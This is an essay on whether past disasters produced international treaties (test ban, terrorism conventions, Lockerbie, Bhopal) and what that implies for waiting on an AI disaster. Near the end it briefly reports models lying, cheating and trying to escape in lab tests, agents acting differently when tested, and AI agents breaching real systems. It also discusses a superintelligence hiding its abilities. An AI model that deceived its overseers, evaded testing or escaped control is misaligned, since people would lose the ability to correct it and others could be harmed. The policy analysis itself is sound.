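The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a treaty to ban nuclear tests in October 1958. Fallout had made testing unpopular, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three governments disagreed mainly about underground tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from far away, but they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

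*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that by the spring of 1960 the governments were close to a ban on all but small underground tests. They still had to agree on the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the small tests. Leaders might have settled both points at a summit, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of almost three years. So two crises had already occurred during the talks without helping them.

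On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft test-ban treaties at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The first would have banned all nuclear tests and provided for inspections, while the second would have banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspections. In their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy and Macmillan (1962) said they preferred the first but would sign the second if governments could agree on nothing wider.

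The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected both. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), he argued that a partial ban would make underground tests legal and give people the illusion that the danger had passed while the arms race continued. The British delegate, Joseph Godber, could not see how banning three kinds of test would make the fourth any more legal.

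A month later the Soviet position was more flexible. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), dated 28 September, Khrushchev offered to sign the partial ban if the nuclear powers also stopped underground tests while they negotiated about them, for five years if necessary. If the talks failed and the United States then resumed underground testing, the Soviet Union would be free to test in the atmosphere again. He also accepted British scientists' idea of unmanned seismic stations, with two or three on the territory of each nuclear power.

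In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy replied on 8 October that they were "within striking distance" of the partial treaty. But he would not accept the moratorium, and did not feel he could ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the talks on underground tests failed. He thought a full ban would need many more seismic stations and, even then, some inspections. He hoped to have the partial treaty by 1 January 1963.

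Eight days after he sent this reply, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The partial ban was by then nearly ready for agreement. Governments had a draft, a conference to negotiate in, agreed facts about detection and an affordable way to comply. The Soviet Union could still block it, but its objection had narrowed to one condition. The full ban was much further off, because the two sides disagreed about whether to have inspectors at all.

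### From the crisis to the treaty

The crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's letters quotes Kennedy's suggestion that the two governments give priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban.

On 19 December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* shows that the Soviet Union had already offered three in August 1960 and withdrawn the offer in November 1961, so this was not a new concession produced by the crisis. Kennedy wanted eight to ten, according to his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). By February the Americans were asking for seven. In April the two Western governments suggested what was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a newspaper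 report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

The two sides were now only one or two inspections a year apart but still failed to agree. The number mattered to the Americans. Their earlier figure of 20 a year was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors. If ten of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, their chance of visiting at least one test site would be 90 per cent with 20 inspections, 53 per cent with seven and 27 per cent with three.

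The Soviet Union objected to what inspectors might learn more than to the number of inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The missile crisis gave him no reason to worry less about that, and in July 1963 he withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections.

The partial ban did not follow directly from the crisis either. Burr and Montford report that Khrushchev refused to consider it until the late spring of 1963. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington, which Khrushchev praised. Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that Khrushchev announced on 2 July that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was feasible. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.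 The treaty covered the same three environments as the draft of August 1962 and included no moratorium on underground tests.

### Crisis, fallout or China

Any explanation of the treaty therefore has to account for why Khrushchev dropped his demand for a moratorium between October 1962 and July 1963.

Concern about fallout explains much about the treaty but not this change. The Nuclear Museum quotes the political scientists Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the ban a direct response to concern about the damage from tests in the oceans and the atmosphere. That fits the text, which bans the tests that spread the most fallout and permits the rest. But people were already worried about fallout in August 1962, when the Soviet Union refused the same treaty. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year.

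The Soviet quarrel with China fits the timing better. It grew much worse in the summer of 1963, and Chinese and Soviet delegations were arguing in Moscow during the test-ban talks. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks quotes a telegram of 18 July in which the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suggested that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would stand alone in refusing. But Harriman presented this as a theory he was only beginning to piece together, and Khrushchev showed no interest when the Americans hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme.

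The quarrel with China, which Harriman thought was behind the treaty, also overlaps with the missile crisis as an explanation. Chinese leaders attacked Khrushchev for putting missiles in Cuba and again for taking them out, which helped worsen the quarrel.

Both superpowers had also finished large series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, so each had less to lose from a ban than in August.

Burr and Montford conclude that the dangers of the crisis increased both sides' interest in a test ban. If so, it is odd that Khrushchev did not accept the partial ban that winter. He may have tried for the full ban first, by offering inspections, and settled for the partial one when that failed. The crisis would then have influenced him throughout, even though its effect on the partial ban took eight months to appear. The public record fits this account, but it also fits one in which China mattered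 more.

Without the crisis, the chance of a partial ban by the end of 1964 would, as a rough judgement, have been a little better than even. The two leaders' positions were already close, and most of the other reasons for signing would have remained. But the near-agreement of 1960 had failed, and the opportunity might not have lasted. In October 1964 Khrushchev lost power and China tested its first bomb, after which he could no longer have used a treaty to isolate China.

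The crisis had a more obvious effect on a smaller agreement. Messages between the superpowers' leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and in June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". Nobody had a strong reason to oppose it. The Option Space, a blog that has compared possible precedents for AI warning shots, describes the hotline and the test ban as narrow first steps that supported later agreements, such as the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

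The full ban made no such progress. Underground testing went on for three decades. States did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Kimball and Boese argue that the partial treaty reduced the pressure for a full one, because it ended the kind of testing that people could see and feared most. Kennedy had also promised an extensive programme of underground tests to win over the American military. Kuznetsov's warning about illusions was self-interested but partly right.

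### September 11 and the definition of terrorism

On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States, killing nearly 3,000 people. The United Nations already had two texts on terrorism at very different stages.

The first was a convention against the financing of terrorism, which France had proposed in 1998 and the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. It requires states to criminalize giving or collecting money for terrorist acts, and to freeze such money. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, and by the day of the attacks it had four, from Botswana, Britain, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan.

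The other 18 followed within six months, and the convention entered into force on 10 April 2002. An earlier UN convention, on terrorist bombings, also needed 22 ratifications, and it took 41 months from its adoption in December 1997 to enter into force in May 2001. At that pace, the financing convention would have entered into force in about May 2003, so the attacks probably brought it forward by only about a year.

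They may have had more influence on membership. The financing convention now has more than 180 parties, including the United States, which joined in June 2002. But the bombings convention has about 170, so most of these countries would probably have joined eventually anyway.

The second text was a comprehensive convention on terrorism, which India had proposed in 1996. Existing treaties covered particular acts, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, while this one was meant to cover terrorism in general. Governments could not agree on whom it should apply to. Members of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference wanted to exempt armed struggle against foreign occupation. Governments also disagreed about whether it should cover violence by state armed forces, which Western governments considered a matter for other branches of law.

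The attacks did give these talks some urgency. By early 2002 negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of the articles but still had two rival versions of the one on exemptions, and more than twenty years later governments had adopted neither.

Both versions of the article would have counted the attacks as terrorism, which helps explain this failure, since a government could condemn the attacks without changing its mind. The governments were arguing about other conflicts, particularly those over Palestine and Kashmir, and they learned nothing new about those from the attacks. The same argument also affected the financing convention. Egypt, Jordan and Syria joined it only with reservations or declarations that struggles against foreign occupation were not terrorism, and many other parties objected.

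Governments found a faster way to create legal duties. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the 11 September attacks, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and bring them to trial. States had to report their progress to a new Council committee within 90 days. The UN Charter requires members to carry out such decisions, so the resolution bound all 189 members without ratification.

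Resolution 1373 probably created worldwide duties faster than any other response to a disaster, but it built on earlier measures. The Council took much of the language on financing from the 1999 convention, which had four parties at the time. Since 1999, it had also been ordering states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan. The new resolution went further because it applied to terrorism everywhere and had no end date.

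The Council managed this partly by not defining terrorism. Each government could apply its own definition, and some used the resolution to justify measures against domestic opponents. The Council also needed far fewer governments to agree than a treaty conference does. Nine of its fifteen members have to vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members can block a resolution by voting against it. A disaster that alarms all five can therefore produce binding duties very quickly.

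The resolution also makes the financing convention's rapid entry into force harder to interpret. It called on states to join the convention as soon as possible, and it imposed many of the same duties on them whether or not they joined. Once a government had changed its laws to comply with the resolution, ratifying the convention required little more.

### A treaty that began with a bombing

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bomber had hidden plastic explosive, which investigators identified as Czechoslovak-made Semtex, in a radio cassette player. Plastic explosives are stable and easy to mould, and have little smell, so airport equipment at the time seldom detected them. On 1 March 1991 states adopted a convention that requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives.

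This is one of the best candidates for a treaty that a disaster started. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's agency for air travel, oversaw the negotiations. Piera Valdés (2025), in *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, traces them to an ICAO committee meeting on 9 January 1989, less than three weeks after the bombing. By mid-February ICAO's Council had asked states to consider how to create an international system for marking explosives. In March a group of specialists concluded that marking was technically possible. In June the Security Council urged ICAO to intensify its work, and that autumn Britain and Czechoslovakia jointly proposed a treaty.

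A British minister told the UK Parliament in 1991 that the two countries had launched their initiative after Lockerbie. Tswanya's history in *Analysis of the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives* (1991) also contains no proposal for such a treaty before the bombing. Neither Tswanya nor Piera Valdés was looking specifically for one, so both could have missed an obscure proposal. The technical idea was certainly older. The US government had funded research on chemical tags for explosives in the 1970s, and in 1986 ICAO's Assembly passed a resolution encouraging research on detecting explosives.

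Earlier bombings had not led to a treaty. At the 1991 conference, Cuba's delegate recalled that plastic explosive had destroyed a Cuban airliner years before, and that ICAO had only condemned the attack. India's delegate made a similar point about the Air India bombing of June 1985. The official inquiry had asked ICAO and its members to review their security measures, but no tangible international measures followed until after Lockerbie. In April 1986 a bomb exploded on a TWA flight approaching Athens. Tswanya calls this the first attack on civil aviation proven to have used plastic explosive.

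The Air India bombing killed 329 people, more than died at Lockerbie, so the number of deaths does not explain why Lockerbie was different. Investigators did identify the explosive and its manufacturer after Lockerbie, which gave governments a specific problem to solve. It probably also mattered that most of the victims were American and that the plane fell on Britain, since both countries had the influence to start a negotiation. If so, triggers for a treaty are less interchangeable than Bundy's comparison to streetcars implies.

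Still, without Lockerbie, another bombing might have started much the same process nine months later. In September 1989 a similar bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over the Sahara, and France was also a permanent member of the Security Council.

ICAO worked unusually hard on the convention. In 1990 alone, a legal subcommittee, the full Legal Committee and the technical group each held a session, and the committee and the technical group also met jointly. Piera Valdés writes that ICAO has never concluded another treaty so quickly, but an earlier one seems to have been just as fast. After gunmen attacked the airports of Vienna and Rome in December 1985, Canada proposed an agreement on airport violence, and states adopted it in February 1988. Each treaty was adopted about 26 months after the attack that preceded it. However, the airport agreement was a short addition to an existing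 convention, while the explosives convention was a new treaty.

Before the bombing, the agreement had only some of the markers of ripeness. Governments had an experienced organisation to negotiate in, and an additive turned out to be affordable, but they apparently had no draft. They faced no determined opponent. Czechoslovakia, which made the explosive, could have opposed the treaty but instead helped to propose it, a few weeks before its communist government fell.

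The negotiators mostly dealt with disagreements by leaving the disputed provisions out. The airlines' association wanted the treaty to cover other industrial explosives eventually, and some governments wanted a wider treaty from the start. The Soviet Union, the United States, France, China and several others objected that the technical work had dealt only with plastic explosives and that a narrow treaty would win acceptance sooner. The rapporteur, the expert who prepared the first draft, wanted to make violations an international crime, and Argentina was still asking for this in 1991. Other governments preferred a British draft that avoided criminal penalties. One delegation suggested inspections, but the convention does not provide for any, and ICAO does not check whether states comply.

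Military stocks were the most sensitive subject. The convention gives armed forces fifteen years to use up or destroy their unmarked explosives, and everyone else three. Even with these concessions, the convention did not enter into force until June 1998, more than nine years after the bombing. The pressure that quickly brought ICAO's members to the conference apparently did much less to make them ratify.

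### Bhopal and chemical accidents

During the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The leak killed thousands of people and injured many more. It was the worst chemical accident on record, but no worldwide treaty on chemical accidents followed.

Governments already had a possible model in the European Community's 1982 directive on major industrial hazards, passed after a chemical plant contaminated the Italian town of Seveso in 1976. The directive required companies to assess dangers and plan for emergencies. But nobody seems to have drafted a worldwide equivalent, and no agency had the role in the chemical industry that the IAEA had in nuclear power.

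The accident also gave other governments less reason to want a treaty, because the gas did not cross a border. The international dispute that Bhopal raised was about companies. India sued Union Carbide in the United States, where a court sent the case back to India, and the company settled for $470 million in 1989. The UN had been negotiating a code of conduct for multinational companies since the 1970s, but rich and poor countries had long disagreed about it. Bhopal did not settle their disagreement, and they abandoned the negotiations in 1992.

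Watanabe noted in 1987 that, after Chernobyl, UNEP had suggested worldwide conventions on chemical accidents, modelled on the IAEA's two conventions. He did not say which accident had prompted the proposal, but a fire near Basel in November 1986 is at least as likely as Bhopal. Water from the firefighting washed pesticides from a warehouse into the Rhine, killing fish far downstream in other countries. Governments then had a recent disaster with effects across borders, a UN body willing to act and two treaties to copy, but they still adopted no worldwide conventions on chemical accidents.

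The reasons for the failure are unclear, but it counts against the view that a disaster and preparation together are usually enough. A defender of that view could reply that copying a treaty about one industry is not the same as preparing one for another. Chemical plants are far more numerous and varied than reactors, so governments would have had to decide which substances and quantities to cover. Most governments may also have regarded pollution from chemical accidents as a matter for neighbouring countries to settle, which would explain why the agreement that did follow was regional.

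In 1992 members of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a convention on industrial accidents with effects across borders. It includes most of what the two nuclear conventions do, such as warnings to neighbours and mutual assistance, and adds some duties to prevent accidents. It entered into force in 2000. It would not have applied to Bhopal, because India is not a member of the commission and the gas stayed inside India.

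The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents in 1993, covering hazards like those at Bhopal. It requires employers to identify and control the dangers of their plants, and authorities to have emergency plans to protect people who live nearby. The convention is open to countries everywhere, but only about twenty have ratified it. India did so in 2008, almost 25 years after the Bhopal leak.

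It would be hard to show that Bhopal caused either agreement. Both came eight or nine years later, and the accidents at Seveso and Basel were closer to the European governments that did much of the work on them. Bhopal probably contributed to a general belief that chemical plants needed stricter rules, which is a much smaller effect than starting a treaty.

### Comparing the cases

Looking at separate proposals after the same disaster gives more comparisons than the four disasters alone.

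| Disaster and proposal | Draft beforehand | Dispute beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis: partial test ban | Yes | Soviet demand for a moratorium on underground tests | Treaty after nine months, without the moratorium |
| Missile crisis: full test ban | Yes | Inspections | No treaty until 1996, and it is not in force |
| September 11: terrorist financing | Yes, already adopted | Little, though some states later made reservations | In force after seven months |
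| September 11: comprehensive terrorism convention | Yes | Definition of terrorism | No treaty |
| September 11: Resolution 1373 | Partly, in the financing convention | Definition of terrorism, which the Council left out | Duties for all UN members after 17 days |
| Lockerbie: marking explosives | None known | No determined opponent | Treaty after 26 months |
| Bhopal: chemical accidents | None known worldwide | Unclear | A regional treaty in 1992 and a little-ratified one in 1993 |

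A prior dispute predicts failure better than a missing draft does. The full test ban and the comprehensive terrorism convention both failed despite having drafts, while the convention on explosives succeeded, apparently without one. When governments did act quickly on a disputed subject, they usually left out the disputed part, as they did with underground tests in the partial test ban and the definition of terrorism in Resolution 1373.

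The partial test ban is the only proposal in the table on which a blocking state clearly gave way. The Soviet Union gave up a condition it had called essential, and the crisis may have been one of the reasons. But admitting inspectors would have been a larger concession, and the treaty let it keep testing underground.

These cases are too few to show how often disasters settle disputes. The full test ban, the comprehensive terrorism convention and the binding safety standards that some governments wanted after Chernobyl each faced a determined opponent on a point that negotiators could not leave out, and all three failed. But if disasters settled such disputes 30 per cent of the time, three failures in a row would still happen about a third of the time. Even at 60 per cent, they would happen about once in sixteen.

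The proposals are not a random sample either, and a dispute is easier to call determined once we know it lasted. Before June 1963, the Soviet Union's refusal of a partial ban could have looked as firm as its refusal of inspections.

A few cases can still refute a general claim. Unless someone finds an earlier draft, Lockerbie shows that governments can reach a binding treaty in just over two years without an existing draft. They already had ICAO to negotiate in, so the case does not show that they could do this without such an organisation.

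## What the answer implies for waiting on an AI disaster

In debates on AI, a warning shot is an event that shows the danger of future systems without being a global catastrophe. Some people expect one to lead to international agreements on AI, as they believe Chernobyl did for nuclear accidents. How reasonable that hope is depends on whether past disasters caused agreements or only set their date, and on how far governments have already prepared.

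### Who expects a disaster to help

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that nearly all the chief executives of leading AI companies have admitted that AI poses an enormous risk to humanity. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, one of them, whom Russell did not name, told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate AI. The executive seems to have meant that the other outcomes were worse.

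Russell himself opposes waiting. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*, he predicts that after such a disaster people would demand that companies shut AI down, wasting trillions of dollars of investment. Futurism's *Blast Radius* quotes Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, who has a similar fear and makes a comparison with the Hindenburg, the airship whose destruction in 1937 ended public interest in airships. But airlines gave up airships without any treaty, and they had aeroplanes instead. A government that considers AI essential to its defence would find AI much harder to give up.

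Chatham House makes the most developed case for using a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress towards binding rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They think governments should prepare to use a crisis, though they do not want one.

They propose drafting treaties now and keeping them until a crisis creates demand. States would settle a draft's scope, main duties and wording in advance, but build it from separate parts so they could adopt those that suited the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines", or risks and uses of AI that they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a prearranged response, such as reporting the threat if somebody used AI to design a biological weapon. Other proposals include back-channels between governments, technical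 means of shutting models down, and formal crisis powers for the public institutes that test AI for safety.

Their example of a ready-made text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. An American-led draft existed years before enough governments supported it. But no disaster preceded the amendment's adoption, so it is better evidence for drafting early than for expecting a crisis to help.

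Wilkinson and colleagues would also leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until states approve the treaty. This would make drafting easier, but disputes over such questions stopped the full nuclear test ban and the binding reactor standards, so a draft that leaves them open is less ready than it looks.

### Which disasters might lead to an agreement

A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19 as precedents for AI suggests that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an agreement under five conditions:

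- Institutions with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exist.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests are aligned.
- Workable solutions are available.

Two of the conditions, clear causes and harm across borders, depend on the disaster itself. The other conditions overlap with the markers of ripeness, and governments can work on them before a disaster. The last condition may be too strict, since manufacturers had no proven substitute for the main refrigerant when states adopted the Montreal Protocol.

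Wilkinson and colleagues add that the harm should fall equally on all the major powers. Otherwise, a country that suffers less may see an advantage or blame its rivals. They think the best prospects would come from an economic or infrastructure crisis like that of 2007–08, when every large economy had failing banks. But that crisis did not produce a banking treaty. The Basel III rules that followed, on how much capital banks must hold, are standards that governments choose to put into national law.

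An AI disaster will probably not have a clear cause. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) helps bring down a power grid, investigators may have to work out whether the cause was a fault in the model, careless use by a company or a deliberate attack. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and at first nobody could confirm whether the attackers had used AI.

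A pandemic would be even harder to trace. Scientists have not settled the origin of Covid-19, and a virus designed with AI might look like any other. The best evidence might be the designer's conversations with a model. The company that ran the model might have deleted them or have reason to hide them, and a careful attacker would use a model that no company monitors.

### Whether anyone would recognise the warning

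Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the strategy of waiting. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at almost every mental task. In an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that a hostile superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment, so any disaster that humanity survives would almost certainly involve a much less capable system.

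People might draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, companies could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Covid-19 as a precedent. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and many still consider a laboratory leak possible. Even a small chance that such research had killed millions might have been enough reason to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 they were continuing with few restrictions.

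Warnings can also arrive too gradually. Researchers have caught models lying, cheating and trying to escape in laboratory tests, usually in mild or contrived forms. Each case makes a slightly worse one seem less newsworthy.

A disaster could still be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States responded to September 11 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. Politicians might likewise use a minor AI accident to ban superintelligence if enough of them already favoured a ban. This is close to the view that a disaster and earlier preparation are both needed, except that the preparation is mainly convincing people.

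The claim that superintelligence gives no warning is hard to assess because nobody has observed a superintelligence. It is most plausible if abilities rise very quickly or if a system can hide them. If abilities rise more slowly across several companies, one system might seriously try to escape human control and fail before another could succeed. That failed attempt would be a relevant warning, though people might still ignore it.

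Other people think no disaster is needed because concern is already growing. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Job losses could turn voters against AI without any accident. Politicians may take the danger more seriously than they took nuclear accidents or CFCs, because superintelligence could kill them too.

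Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, as some people who make this argument point out, but they responded by trying to build the weapons first. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to achieve it. Recognising a danger can lead governments to negotiate, but it does not remove the disputes that block a treaty.

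### How a shock could speed up rivalry

A disaster can also reveal how powerful a technology is. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States responded by spending far more on missiles and space. An AI system that won a battle or broke into a well-defended network might have the same effect, because governments would conclude that they needed such a system too.

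The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, already calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If such an attack caused a disaster, American officials would probably blame China before they blamed AI, and call for better American models.

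Who seemed responsible would therefore matter a great deal. If a company lost control of its own model and the model damaged several countries, no government would have gained from it, and each might fear its own companies could be next. An attack by one state on another would turn attention to the attacker. The U-2 incident, which derailed the test-ban talks in 1960, is a small parallel. Terrorism falls in between. It threatens every government, but better AI defences are an obvious response that requires no treaty.

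### How ripe an agreement on AI is

Two possible agreements are worth assessing separately. One, similar to the convention on nuclear accidents, would require governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The other would set enforceable limits on developing the most capable AI models.

| Marker of ripeness | Duty to report incidents | Limits on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | Promises to share alerts, but no known treaty draft by governments | Drafts by private groups only |
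| Body to negotiate in | Forums for discussion | Forums for discussion |
| Agreed facts | Incidents have happened, but there is no agreed threshold for reporting them | Serious disagreement about the risk |
| Affordable compliance | Probably | Expensive, and hard to verify |
| No determined opponent | Probably, for a limited duty | No, because the United States opposes global regulation |

The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would limit how much computing power developers could use to train a model. No government seems to have proposed the draft as a basis for negotiations.

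Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the more modest Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

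Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. These are only topics to negotiate, and governments have yet to write the text. But a one-year deadline could help, as the anniversary that brought governments to Rio in 1992 did.

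Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that governments should build cooperation through two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel. It also reports that he renewed his call for talks on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The Dialogue gives every country a voice, but it has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

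Existing arms control bodies have not filled the gap. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, note that negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft final document of the 2026 review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference then failed to agree on any final document. Shaw and his co-authors want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint before a crisis, and they started a series of conferences for this purpose in April 2026.

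The scientific panel should give governments common evidence, as the ozone layer assessments did. Those assessments drew on measurements and fairly well-tested chemistry, while Computer Weekly quotes Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution calling the evidence from AI testing "thin". She also warns that AI agents may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Governments have not settled basic terms either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed superintelligence in November, they did not discuss how to define it.

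Complying with a rule to report incidents would risk little beyond embarrassment and revealing a weakness. Limits on frontier models would be harder to comply with, because they would mean giving up profits and possibly military power. They would also be hard to check, because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. Shaw and colleagues point out that a model's danger depends heavily on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it may influence. Large data centres are easier to find and count than models, but an inspector who counted the chips would still not know what they were computing.

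Wilkinson and colleagues think China could not let outsiders have access to its training processes or to the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Soviet Union objected to test-ban inspectors for a similar reason. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens its warnings about AI with that dispute.

The United States and China held official talks on AI in 2024, then none for about two years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). American officials hoped to hold separate talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September, but after many delays AI became one item in a meeting on trade and other issues. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought a deal would fit on one page.

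The September summit produced a plan for a communication channel on AI incidents and an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent said the dialogue would cover assessing models before companies deploy them and keeping them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). But EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents has a similar gap, because it never defines which accidents are serious enough to report.

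When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

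Some American security analysts oppose restrictions in principle. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. China's position is harder to judge, because Xi favours coordination in general terms but nobody has tested this by offering China a treaty with inspections.

Neither a duty to report AI incidents nor limits on frontier models are ready for agreement, although the reporting duty is much closer. It resembles the measures that governments adopted quickly after past shocks, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Limits on frontier models more closely resemble the full nuclear test ban, but they lack the agreed science and years of formal negotiation that preceded it.

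### What the incidents of 2026 led to

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

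These incidents did far less harm than Chernobyl, but they can serve as a small test of how governments respond. Australia planned national regulation. In the United States, Trump brought together technology executives in September, and they signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports. International responses included the planned channel between the United States and China and the promise in the Paris Call to share alerts. In Barbados, Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). None of these measures is a binding agreement between states.

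The dates suggest that the incidents did not start the diplomacy. Trump and Xi had agreed to resume talks in May, before the breach in Australia, and Chatham House had proposed back-channels in March. The incidents may still have influenced what the two governments discussed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for the incident line before the September summit began. Several incidents were public by then, but this is weak evidence of their influence, because diplomats would probably have chosen such a line anyway.

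The breach in Australia shows what a duty to report might add. The Soviet Union took two days to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident, whereas Australia waited about three months to learn of a breach of its own system. But OpenAI, not the American government, had the information. A convention like the 1986 one binds only states, so it would have helped only if American law had also required the company to report.

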